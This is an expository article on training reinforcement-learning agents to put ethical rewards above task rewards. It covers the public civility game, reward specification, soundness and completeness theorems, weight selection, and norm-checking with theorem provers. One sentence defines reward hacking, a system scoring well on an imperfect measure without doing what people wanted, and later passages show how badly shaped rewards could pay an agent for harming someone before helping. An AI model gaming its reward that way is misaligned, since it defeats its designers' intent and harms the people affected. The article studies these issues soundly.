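# Training agents to rank ethics above self-interest: what ethical rewards can and cannot encode

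## Agents that learn from two rewards, one ethical and one individual

Machine ethics studies how machines can come to behave ethically towards people and one another. One of its methods trains an agent on two rewards at once. The agent receives the individual reward for doing its own task, such as reaching a destination quickly. The ethical reward is negative for breaches of moral norms and positive for praiseworthy acts. The designer arranges the training so that the agent puts ethical conduct first when the two rewards conflict, and pursues its task as far as ethical conduct allows.

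Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in Barcelona have developed this method in the most detail, in a series of papers that began in 2020. They define ethical behaviour mathematically, calculate how much weight the ethical reward needs, and prove that under certain assumptions the best policy for the combined reward is ethical by their definition. Most of their papers use the same small example to explain the idea.

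### The public civility game

*A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced the public civility game. Two agents cross a small grid every day, each heading to its own goal, as people might walk from home to work. A piece of rubbish on the grid can block an agent's path.

On each tick, an agent takes one of six actions. It can move forward, left or right, or push the rubbish in one of those directions. Pushing works only if the rubbish is directly in front of the agent. Two agents cannot stand on the same cell. The day ends when both have arrived, or after 20 ticks at the latest.

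An agent that finds rubbish in its way has roughly three options. It can push the rubbish aside at once, even if that hits the other agent. It can wait for the other agent to move and then push the rubbish aside. Or it can push the rubbish to the nearest bin, which takes longer. The moral value here is civility. Under this game's definition of civility, throwing rubbish at the other agent is forbidden and taking it to a bin is praiseworthy. Pushing it aside when nobody gets hurt is neither.

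In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) reduced the game to one learner, the agent on the left. The agent on the right now follows a fixed routine. It walks forward, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

### States, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each tick it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero, and the environment moves to a new state. In the civility game, a state consists only of the positions of the left agent, the right agent and the rubbish, so it doesn't record how the rubbish got where it is or whom it hit on the way.

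The standard mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov decision process. It lists the states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" refers to an assumption: what happens next depends on the present state and action alone, and not on the path that led there. (With several learners the model becomes a Markov game, which is the form the 2020 paper uses.)

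A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. "If rubbish lies ahead and the other agent is close, wait" would be a fragment of one. To compare policies, researchers look at the return, which is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects over a run, usually with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

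Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action taken at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. It is 0.7 in both versions of the civility game. An immediate reward of 1 counts in full, but the same reward counts as 0.7 if it comes one tick later, 0.49 two ticks later, and less than 0.03 ten ticks later. With discounting this steep, each tick of delay noticeably reduces the value of arriving.

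Chance plays a part in the game, so one policy can yield different returns on different days. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is therefore its expected return:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s, \pi\,\right]$$

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state.

The agent has to find such a policy without knowing the rules of the game in advance. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return if the agent takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for that step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes tries a random one in case the table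 is wrong. In the one-learner game, the returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

A table needs a row for every state, so it can't be used for problems as large as chess. Larger systems use a neural network instead. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) keeps to tables because tabular algorithms are proven to reach an optimal policy, while neural ones are not. Without that proof, the agent may never find an optimal policy, so a guarantee that every optimal policy is ethical helps little.

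### Two rewards and the value vector

A multi-objective Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with several rewards for each action instead of one. The civility game has an individual reward, usually written $R_0$, for reaching the goal quickly and an ethical reward for civility. Each policy therefore has two expected returns, which form its value vector, $(V_0, V_e)$. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which restates the Barcelona definitions, splits $V_e$ into one return for following norms and another for praiseworthy acts.

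Single numbers can always be ranked from worst to best, but vectors sometimes can't. Of the three policies, shoving the rubbish away at once has the highest individual return and the lowest ethical return, carrying it to the bin has the reverse, and waiting falls in between on both. These returns alone don't determine which policy is best, so someone has to add a rule, either weighting the rewards and summing them or ranking one strictly above the other. As Rodríguez Soto points out, giving an agent a second, ethical reward doesn't guarantee anything about its conduct, which depends on which objective gets priority.

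The 2020 experiments show how strongly the agents' behavior depends on the rewards. The researchers trained both agents under three regimes, 300 times each, and then measured how they behaved.

| Rewards during learning | Average ticks to the goal | Episodes with an agent hurt | Episodes with the rubbish in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Individual, plus a penalty for hitting the other agent | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
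| The same, plus a reward for using the bin | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The trip takes 3 ticks when no rubbish is in the way. The difference between 4.05 and 4.08 is smaller than the reported margin of 0.1, so in this set-up nearly all the delay comes from not hitting anyone, and using the bin adds almost no time. Being civil is therefore easy here. In this first paper, the researchers chose the sizes of the penalty and the bonus by hand; the method for computing them came later.

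The later method has two steps. In the first, reward specification, the designer turns a moral value into an ethical reward function. In the second, ethical embedding, the designer combines that function with the individual reward into a single reward at each time step, so that an ordinary single-reward algorithm such as Q-learning can train the agent.

### From logical rules to learned ethics

Before researchers used rewards to teach machines ethics, programmers tried to write down ethical theories such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics in a form that a machine could apply. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes how such logic-based methods long dominated the field. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) explains that people can read these top-down rules and a regulator can check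 whether a system keeps them. But nobody has managed to define "harm" for every situation a robot might meet, and rules can contradict each other. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot caught between two of its laws reaches deadlock and leaves its human colleagues in danger.

Bottom-up methods instead let a system learn preferences from human behaviour or ratings, with no stated principle. They adapt better to situations that nobody foresaw. Their weaknesses include reward hacking, where a system scores well on an imperfect measure without doing what people wanted. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also object that copying people aligns a machine with human habits, which may not be ethical. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, even if its training data show people stealing.

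Ethical rewards fall between these two approaches. People state the norm, and the agent learns by trial and error how to act under it. The balance between stated norms and learning can vary widely. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), an early example, derived an ethical reward from data on human behavior and added it to the ordinary task reward to encourage conduct such as helping injured people or not hitting animals while driving. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a more symbolic system in which software judges use formal argumentation to assess the learner's actions against moral values.

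*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is the first systematic review of this work. A search of seven databases returned 605 papers published before 4 January 2024. It is unclear how many were kept, because the introduction gives 62 and the account of the selection gives 48. The most common way to make an agent ethical was to change its reward function. The review's tables list 22 papers that did this and 8 that altered the policy directly. Thirteen papers used multi-objective reinforcement learning, and fourteen used ordinary single-reward algorithms.

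The review found that most papers did not say which moral theory they followed, so the reviewers had to infer one. They counted a paper as deontological, or based on duty, if it encoded norms. They usually counted the rest as consequentialist, or based on outcomes, unless a paper drew on virtues or human judgements. Four of the papers, all by the same team, use the public civility game, yet the reviewers' table lists two as deontological and two as consequentialist. This suggests that the labels are only loosely tied to the mathematics. Few teams shared test settings, so researchers mostly compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics built in, and seldom with a rival method.

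### Why the individual reward stands for self-interest

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define the individual reward simply as a measure of how well the agent does the task its designers built it for, leaving ethics aside. Yet they also write that ethical conduct is "in the best interest of the agent" in the environment their algorithm builds. Rodríguez Soto's thesis traces this language to mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets up rules and incentives for participants whose preferences the designer cannot change, and to the study of social dilemmas, situations in which everyone loses if everyone looks after themselves. Borrowing from these fields is useful because someone who runs an environment may have no access to the code of the agents that enter it, and can influence them only through the rewards for their actions.

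*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives agents moral rewards in games where individual interest conflicts with the collective outcome. Knoks and Slavkovik note that textbooks often present the goal as the agent's own, and they take such descriptions at face value "for illustrative purposes". This gives them a domain of prudence, in which an action is good or bad for the agent. They treat morality as a separate domain with its own reward function, since what is best for an agent can be morally bad.

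Calling one reward "individual" and the other "ethical" is a convention. A designer supplies both. A table of estimated returns has no welfare that anyone could harm or promote, so being late in the civility game does not harm the agent. If someone swapped the two labels and left the numbers alone, Q-learning on the sum of the rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour.

The convention does reflect a real conflict between objectives, and the conflict is sharper in the civility game than in a classic social dilemma because both agents do slightly better when both are uncivil than when both are civil. In the two-agent version, each agent gets an individual reward of 5.45 if both shove the rubbish away, even with injuries deducted, and 5.30 if both are civil. Looking further ahead at their own returns would not lead these agents to put the rubbish in the bin, so the incentive to be civil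 has to come from outside the individual reward.

Measured by the individual reward alone, the civil policy is a sacrifice, because the agent arrives later. Once the designer adds the ethical reward, the civil policy earns the highest total reward, and "best interest" now refers to that total. The method therefore ranks ethics above self-interest only if self-interest means the individual reward alone. If it means whatever the agent maximises, the designer has ranked nothing above self-interest and has only added a reward for ethical conduct.

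### What the method leaves open

Writing a norm as a reward can leave out the reason for it and the duties that follow from breaking it. "Do not throw rubbish at people" is a rule with a reason behind it, and breaking it may create new duties, such as helping the person who got hit. In the game, the rule becomes a number subtracted from the agent's reward when it takes a certain action in a certain state. Vishwanath and colleagues regard it as settled that techniques with several objectives or constraints can produce much ethical behaviour, and advise researchers to concentrate on this problem of how objectives and constraints can represent ethics.

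The other question is whether an agent trained this way internalises the norm, holding it as its own in some sense, or only conforms to it, doing what it requires for whatever reason. In the 2020 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the agents that learned to use the bin as having "internalised the moral value of civility". Agents that learned only from the penalty had, in their account, internalised just the minimal part of that value, much like people at the intermediate stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Their measurements were travel time, injuries, where the rubbish ended up and how much reward the agents collected.

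## Turning moral norms into reward numbers

Reward specification turns a moral value, such as civility, into a number for every action in every state. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe this process in their 2022 paper. Most of the moral content enters in the first few definitions, before the agent has learned anything.

### Norms and scores

They define a moral value $v$ as a pair:

$$v = \langle N_v, E_v \rangle$$

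$N_v$ is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges a single action. The evaluation function $E_v$ scores actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). To be consistent with the norms, it must give prohibited actions a negative score and obligatory actions a score of at least zero.

Civility has one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with rubbish. Hitting scores −1 and binning scores 1.

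A norm in this scheme names an action and applies wherever that action is available, with no further conditions. But the agent in the civility game has no action called "hit". It can only move or push, and whether a push does harm depends on who stands in the next cell. So the designer has to label certain pushes in certain states as "hit" and others as "bin". In doing so, the designer decides what counts as hurting a person, and the later steps all depend on that decision.

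The evaluation function is included because norms alone leave out acts that are good to do although nobody has a duty to do them. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, and charity is a common example. Many ethical theories sorted actions into the obligatory, the prohibited and the permitted. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers including J. O. Urmson and Roderick Chisholm discussed supererogatory acts, which fit badly into this scheme.

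With norms alone, the designer of the civility game could make putting rubbish in the bin either permitted or obligatory, but neither would work well. If binning is merely permitted, it earns the same ethical reward as pushing the rubbish aside, so the agent chooses based on its individual reward and does whatever is quicker. If binning is obligatory, pushing rubbish aside is a breach even when it harms no one, which isn't what civility means in this game.

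### Penalties, praise and their sum

Take a norm $n$ about an action $k$. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is:

$$P_n(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits } k \text{ and } a = k \\ -1 & \text{if } n \text{ obliges } k,\ k \text{ is available in } s,\ \text{and } a \neq k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The normative part of the ethical reward adds up the penalties for all the norms, and the evaluative part takes the score of any praiseworthy act:

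$$R_{\text{norm}}(s,a) = \sum_{n \in N_v} P_n(s,a) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{praise}}(s,a) = \max(0,\, E_v(a))$$

The ethical reward is their plain sum, $R_e = R_{\text{norm}} + R_{\text{praise}}$. For the civility game this gives:

| Act | Normative part | Evaluative part | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing rubbish at the other agent | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pushing rubbish aside, harming nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
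| Pushing rubbish into the bin | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The individual reward stays separate at this stage. It is 20 when the agent is at its goal and −1 on every other tick. The ethical weight that later combines the two rewards does not affect what counts as ethical.

The formulas discard some of what the designer put in. They cut scores off at zero, so negative scores never affect the reward. The penalty for hitting is 1 because a norm prohibits it, and it would still be 1 if hitting had a score of −0.1. If the designer prohibited both littering and killing, the agent would receive the same penalty for either. Acts that are blameworthy but permitted earn 0, like neutral ones, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did not want to restrict the agent's choices further. Permissions have no effect on the reward. One practical advantage is that the designer only has to score the acts that seem praiseworthy,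 which may be a small part of everything the agent can do.

### The soundness theorem

By the paper's definition, an agent behaves ethically if it complies with every norm and also acts in the most praiseworthy way. For a policy $\pi^*$, this means that its two ethical returns satisfy:

$$V_{\text{norm}}^{\pi^*} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{praise}}^{\pi^*} = \max_{\pi} V_{\text{praise}}^{\pi}$$

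By the soundness theorem, if an environment has at least one ethical policy, then every policy that is optimal for the ethical reward $R_e$ is ethical.

To prove this, let $M$ be the highest possible return from praise. Penalties are never positive, so $V_{\text{norm}}$ cannot exceed 0 and no policy's total return can exceed $M$. An ethical policy reaches $M$ exactly, so every optimal policy must reach it too. A policy can do that only with no penalties and the full $M$ of praise, because neither part can exceed its maximum to make up for a loss in the other.

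In the one-learner civility game, a policy that shoves the rubbish away regardless has an ethical return of −0.5. A policy that follows the norm but does nothing more has 0.12. The civil policy has the highest ethical return, 0.24, as the theorem requires. This is about the value of a single reward of 1 received on the fifth tick, with a discount factor of 0.7.

The definition is stricter than the philosophy behind it. The reward has a separate term for acts beyond duty, but an agent must still perform them to count as ethical. Binning the rubbish was supposed to be good but optional, yet an agent that harmlessly pushes it aside fails the definition because it could have earned more praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that binning is therefore the only ethical behaviour in the game. They concede that this may seem too restrictive, but argue that their guarantees depend on it, much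 as game theory depends on the assumption that rational agents always maximise utility.

The theorem also assumes that a single policy both avoids every breach and earns the most praise. Suppose that the agent can reach two pieces of rubbish only by pushing a third piece into the other agent. If it hurts nobody, it bins nothing and its ethical total is 0. If it hits the other agent and then bins both pieces, its total is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, so the ethical reward favours hurting someone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the policy that earns the most praise here is not one that avoids every breach.

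Because of discounting, whether good deeds outweigh a hit depends on when each happens. If the hit comes on the first tick and two binnings follow on the next two, the total is −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19, which is still more than the 0 for doing neither. If a binning comes on the first tick and the hit on the second, one binning is enough, because the total is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues liken their assumption to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, though their assumption is stronger. In the example, the agent can keep every norm by leaving the rubbish alone, but it can't also collect all the praise on offer, which it has no duty to collect.

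Because the reward is a plain sum of its normative and evaluative parts, enough good deeds can outweigh a breach of a norm. The paper justifies the sum by treating the two parts as equally important, citing the ethics literature. But it also describes norms as the minimum conditions of morality and praiseworthy acts as ideals that people can recommend but not require. On that view, extra good deeds shouldn't make up for a failure to meet the minimum. A larger penalty would raise the number of good deeds needed to outweigh a breach, but only a strict ranking of norms above praise would stop good deeds from outweighing one.

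### Conflicts, exceptions and deadlines

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the norms of a moral value never contradict each other. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasons that a true moral dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would. His argument doesn't cover the many conflicts between norms that have an obvious answer.

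In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) gives the example of a parent driving a dying child to hospital. One norm forbids speeding and another requires it. If each breach carries a penalty of 1, speeding and not speeding both score −1, though few people would consider them equally bad.

Norms can cause this problem without conflicting in the ordinary sense. An agent takes one action per time step, so if it could start on either of two obligations, the penalty function records a breach of the one it leaves for later. For example, a person can return two library books to two desks, one after the other. In the 2022 construction, every policy for this errand results in at least one recorded breach, so the soundness theorem doesn't apply.

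The same clause causes a problem with deadlines. Suppose the agent must return a book within five ticks and could do so on any of them. If it returns the book on the fifth tick, it meets the deadline but gets four penalties. If it throws the book away on the first tick, it gets only one, because returning the book is no longer an available action. A designer could avoid this by adding a clock to the state and penalising the agent only when the deadline passes. But then the norm would depend on the time, and the definition of a norm doesn't include such a condition.

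Neufeld handles exceptions and conflicts between norms by using a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, to find breaches. At each step, software translates the current state and the norms into a logic in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. If the prover derives that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty. Otherwise it receives 0. A designer can write "do not proceed at a red light", add a permission to turn right when it is safe, and rank the permission above the prohibition. Other rules define when one thing counts as another, such as turning right counting as proceeding.

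The method's main test was a small Pac-Man game with one ghost, which Pac-Man can eat for 200 extra points after swallowing a power pellet. The main norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. An ordinary Q-learning agent ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game. With the penalties, the average fell to 0.142, and the share of games won rose from 68.5% to 82%. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the average returned to 0.851.

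A larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost had too many possible situations to list in a table, so the agent estimated its returns from a few features of each situation. This agent never learned to use the permission because one of its features was the number of ghosts nearby, regardless of colour, so it could not tell a ghost it was allowed to eat from one it was not. After Neufeld split that feature by colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. Correct penalties are of little use if the agent's features omit the distinction the norm depends on.

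The prover also settles the speeding case. If the designer ranks the duty to save the child higher, speeding complies with the norms and incurs no penalty. Neufeld points out that this is sometimes too lenient. Someone who makes two promises that can't both be kept has caused the conflict, and a designer might want to penalize the agent whichever promise it breaks, so that it learns to avoid such situations. Neufeld leaves open how to distinguish these conflicts from ones that aren't the agent's fault. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suspect that balancing rewards becomes more arbitrary as the number of dilemmas grows, and they instead state obligations in a logic outside the reward.

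### Duties that arise from a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises because the agent has broken another duty. For example, someone who hits a passer-by ought to help them. An agent with a perfect policy might seldom need such duties, but trained agents are not perfect. Even with the penalties, Pac-Man ate a ghost about once every seven games.

The classic example comes from a 1963 paper by Chisholm. Neufeld reduces the pattern to two norms and three actions. In an everyday case, you ought to visit a friend, and if you don't visit, you ought to phone. Visiting is best, phoning is second best, and doing neither is worst.

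The 2022 construction cannot state the second norm, because "if you don't visit" is a condition. The designer can leave the norm out or make phoning an unconditional duty, and neither gives the right order:

| How the designer writes the norms | Visit | Phone | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to visit only | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Duty to visit and duty to phone, no conditions | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| One penalty for each norm broken, with the condition | 0 | −1 | −2 |

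In the top row, an agent that has decided not to visit has no reason to phone. In the middle row, phoning is as good as visiting.

The theorem prover can represent the condition, but it also fails to separate phoning from doing nothing. Neufeld gives two reasons. First, the software describes the state before the agent acts, so the description omits that the agent isn't visiting, and the duty to phone never takes effect. Including the chosen action in the description easily fixes this. The second, harder problem comes from a rule that the agent can take only one action at a time. Under this rule, a duty to visit implies a prohibition on every other action, including phoning. The rule has no exceptions, so it overrides the duty to phone. The prover therefore classes both phoning and doing nothing as forbidden, with the same penalty.

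Neufeld suggests graded penalties, which would grow with how much of the norm system an action violates. The paper does not test them, but in theory they work on this example. Phoning breaks one norm and doing nothing breaks two, which gives the correct order in the bottom row of the table.

Neufeld proves that the size of a single fixed penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because doubling every penalty leaves the policies in the same order. With graded penalties, the ratios between them do matter. If the penalty is 1 for a missed visit and another 1 for failing to call, then one missed visit without a call is exactly as bad as two missed visits with calls (before discounting). Someone has to decide whether that is right, because the norms don't specify how the two compare.

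Grading is also not enough when the second duty falls due after the breach. The state in the civility game doesn't record whether the learner has hit anyone, so the reward for walking on must be the same either way. The state needs at least one extra entry to record whether the learner has hurt someone and not yet helped them.

With that entry and a new "help" action, the designer can penalise the agent for walking on while the other agent needs help. Hitting nobody has a return of 0, hitting and then helping at once has −1, and hitting and then walking on has −1 − 0.7 = −1.7, which is the right order. But this depends on help being available immediately. If the agent must first walk over to the injured agent, the rule about available actions lets it avoid the extra penalty by keeping its distance. The designer would also have to penalise leaving the scene or ending the day without having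 helped.

A duty to make amends should enter the reward as a penalty for failing to make them, rather than as praise for helping. If helping earned praise, the agent could gain by first hurting someone. Suppose the assault earns −1, and helping takes two steps, such as fetching a bandage and putting it on, that each earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.7, hitting someone and then helping them gives −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19, which is more than the agent gets for leaving them unharmed. The assumption of the soundness theorem would also fail, because the policy with the most praise would include an assault.

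A designer can handle Chisholm's pattern by combining graded penalties with a memory of the breach. This works only for breaches the designer foresaw, and each one needs its own entry in the state and its own penalty.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

Designers can try to learn these numbers from people instead of choosing them all by hand. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn a separate reward function for each value, which represents what that value means. They then learn a set of weights for how much each person cares about each value.

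To learn the meaning of a value, they use comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Each comparison states how much better one trajectory does on that value than the other. A neural network then looks for a reward function $R$ whose totals reproduce these judgements, using a standard formula for the strength of the preference for $\tau$ over $\tau'$:

$$p(\tau \text{ over } \tau') = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + e^{R(\tau')}}$$

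Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights by working backwards from a person's choices to the rewards that would explain them. In the running example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted double, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency, which matters more to them.

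All the tests used simulated agents. The method recovered the true rewards almost perfectly in a route-choice problem based on Shanghai's road network, because those rewards were simple weighted sums of features such as travel time. It did less well in a firefighting simulation, where the rewards followed rules that depended on context. This suggests that it may also struggle to learn moral norms with exceptions, which depend on context too.

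Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to groups. Their algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and clusters agents that weight the values similarly. The cluster's ranking of trajectories matched the agents' own rankings in about 97% of test comparisons for firefighting and 91% for a driving task. Agreement on the meaning of comfort in the driving task was only about 75%. Their proposed next steps include value systems that are non-linear or vary with the context.

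A hand-written ethical reward assumes that the designer knows the norms, can recognise every breach and has chosen sensible numbers. The learned rewards assume instead that someone has already listed the values, that people largely agree on what each value means, and that their choices follow their values rationally. Comparisons with degrees have one clear advantage, because they could supply the ratios that graded penalties need.

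The learned systems also assume that a person's overall judgement is a weighted sum, in which enough of one value makes up for a loss on another. This works for choosing a route but poorly for prohibiting theft, because a large enough saving could justify stealing. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues don't represent norms explicitly, but suggest that the environment can include the effects of breaking one, such as the chance of detection and punishment. An undetected breach would then count against the agent only if it also harmed one of the listed values.

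A reward learned from people's preferences also needs a state that records what the agent has done. Suppose people prefer that the agent help rather than walk on when it has just hit someone, but prefer that it walk on when it has hit nobody and the other person is fine. If the state is the same in both cases, the first preference requires a higher reward for helping than for walking on, and the second requires the opposite. No sum of step-by-step rewards fits both, however many comparisons people provide.

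## Choosing a weight large enough for ethics to win

Ethical embedding, the step that turns the two rewards into one, multiplies the ethical reward by a weight and adds it to the individual reward:

$$R(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + w_e\,R_e(s,a)$$

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues fix the weight of the individual reward at 1, which leaves only the ethical weight $w_e$ to choose. If it is too small, the agent earns more by breaking norms. They want a weight under which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal, meaning that it is fully ethical by their definition and has the highest individual return of all fully ethical policies. They look for the smallest such weight, to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original.

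### The convex hull and the smallest weight

Each policy is a point on a graph, with its individual return on the horizontal axis and its ethical return on the vertical axis. For any weight, the two returns combine into a single total, and the best policy is the one with the highest total. When the weight is near zero, that is the policy furthest to the right. As the weight grows, policies higher on the graph become the best, until the best policy is the one at the top.

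The convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight. If you stretched a rubber band around all the points, these policies would lie along its upper right edge. A policy inside the band never has the highest total, so a weighted sum can miss some reasonable compromises. This doesn't affect the ethical-optimal policy, which always lies on the edge because it has the highest possible ethical return.

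The algorithm first computes the convex hull with a method called Convex Hull Value Iteration, which keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single best return. It then picks out the two vectors with the highest ethical returns. Call the higher one $(V_0^*, V_e^*)$ and the runner-up $(V_0', V_e')$. Finally, it finds the weight above which the higher one has the larger total:

$$V_0^* + w_e V_e^* > V_0' + w_e V_e' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_e > \frac{V_0' - V_0^*}{V_e^* - V_e'}$$

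The fraction is the runner-up's advantage on the task divided by its shortfall on ethics. Returns depend on the agent's starting state, so the algorithm solves the inequality for each one and keeps the largest result.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that comparing only two vectors is enough. As the weight grows, the second most ethical policy on the hull is the last one that the ethical policy has to overtake. Without the hull, the comparison would fail. Suppose a policy in the civility game had an ethical return of 0.23 and an individual return of 0.10. It would be the second most ethical policy overall, but the ethical policy has higher ethical and individual returns, so comparing the two would not show how large the weight has to be.

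### The weight for the civility game

The hull of the one-learner civility game consists of the three policies already described: the unethical one shoves the rubbish away regardless, the norm-abiding one only follows the norm, and the ethical one uses the bin.

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Optimal for weights | Total at weight 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 | 1.12 |
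| Norm-abiding | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 | 2.28 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 | 2.29 |

The norm-abiding policy overtakes the unethical one at a weight of (4.67 − 1.43) / (0.12 + 0.50), or about 5.2. The ethical policy overtakes the norm-abiding one at (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. At exactly 7 the two tie at 2.27, so the weight has to be larger than that, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use 7.1.

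The 7 can be read as the reward an agent loses by reaching its goal one tick late. The norm-abiding policy receives exactly half the ethical policy's praise, which suggests that it uses the bin on about half the days. On the other days, the returns fit an agent that reaches its goal on the fifth tick and gets 20. The ethical agent spends that tick pushing the rubbish into the bin, for which it gets −1 plus the weighted praise, and reaches its goal a tick later, when the 20 counts as only 14. The two returns are equal when 20 = −1 + $w_e$ + 14, so $w_e$ = 7.

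The researchers then trained a Q-learning agent on the combined reward with a weight of 7.1. After 5,000 iterations it had learned the ethical policy, with an individual return of 0.59 and an ethical return of 0.24, as the calculation predicted.

The 2022 paper misprints the weight as 0.71 in one place and the final ethical return as 2.4. Both figures probably come from the earlier *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour*, where Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the ethical rewards at 10 and −10 and so needed a weight a tenth as large. Repeating the 2022 experiment with a weight of 0.71 would train an unethical agent, because the unethical policy would total about 4.3 and the ethical one about 0.8.

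### The completeness theorem

A completeness theorem shows that if a finite environment has at least one ethical policy, the algorithm returns a single-reward environment in which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

The proof relies on a finite environment having only finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. It can ignore randomised policies because randomising never raises the best possible return. For any unethical policy, there is a state where its ethical return falls short of the maximum by a gap $d > 0$, though its individual return may exceed an ethical policy's by some lead $l$. Once the weight exceeds $l/d$, the unethical policy has a lower total in that state than the ethical one, and raising the weight further widens the difference.

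Every unethical policy has a cut-off like this. There are finitely many unethical policies, so one cut-off is the largest, and at any weight above it no unethical policy is optimal. An optimal policy always exists, so at these weights it must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical return, so the optimal one has the highest individual return among them, which makes it ethical-optimal.

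The argument can fail if there are infinitely many policies. Suppose a driver can exceed the speed limit by any amount $x$, gains $x$ by doing so, and receives a graded penalty of $x^2$. The total is $x - w_e x^2$, which is highest at $x = 1/(2w_e)$. A weight of 100 reduces the excess to 0.005, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. (A flat penalty for any speeding would avoid this problem as long as the gain from speeding has an upper limit.)

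The theorem covers only optimal policies. During training, the agent still tries random actions, some of which break norms. The designer also needs a complete model of the environment, including every transition probability, to compute the hull, although the Q-learning agent can learn without one.

The theorem also takes the ethical reward as given. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) warn in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* that if a malicious designer supplies a bad ethical reward, agents will maximise it as though it were good. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application.

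### When the agent is only nearly optimal

A neural network lacks the convergence proof of tabular Q-learning, so it may learn a policy that is only approximately optimal. Every optimal policy in the environment is still ethical, but a policy that earns nearly the highest total reward may break norms.

At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy's total is only about 0.5% higher than the norm-abiding policy's, so an agent within 1% of the best total might neglect the bin on half the days. It might instead follow the unethical policy on just under 2% of days and the ethical policy on the rest, which would also lower its average total by less than 1%.

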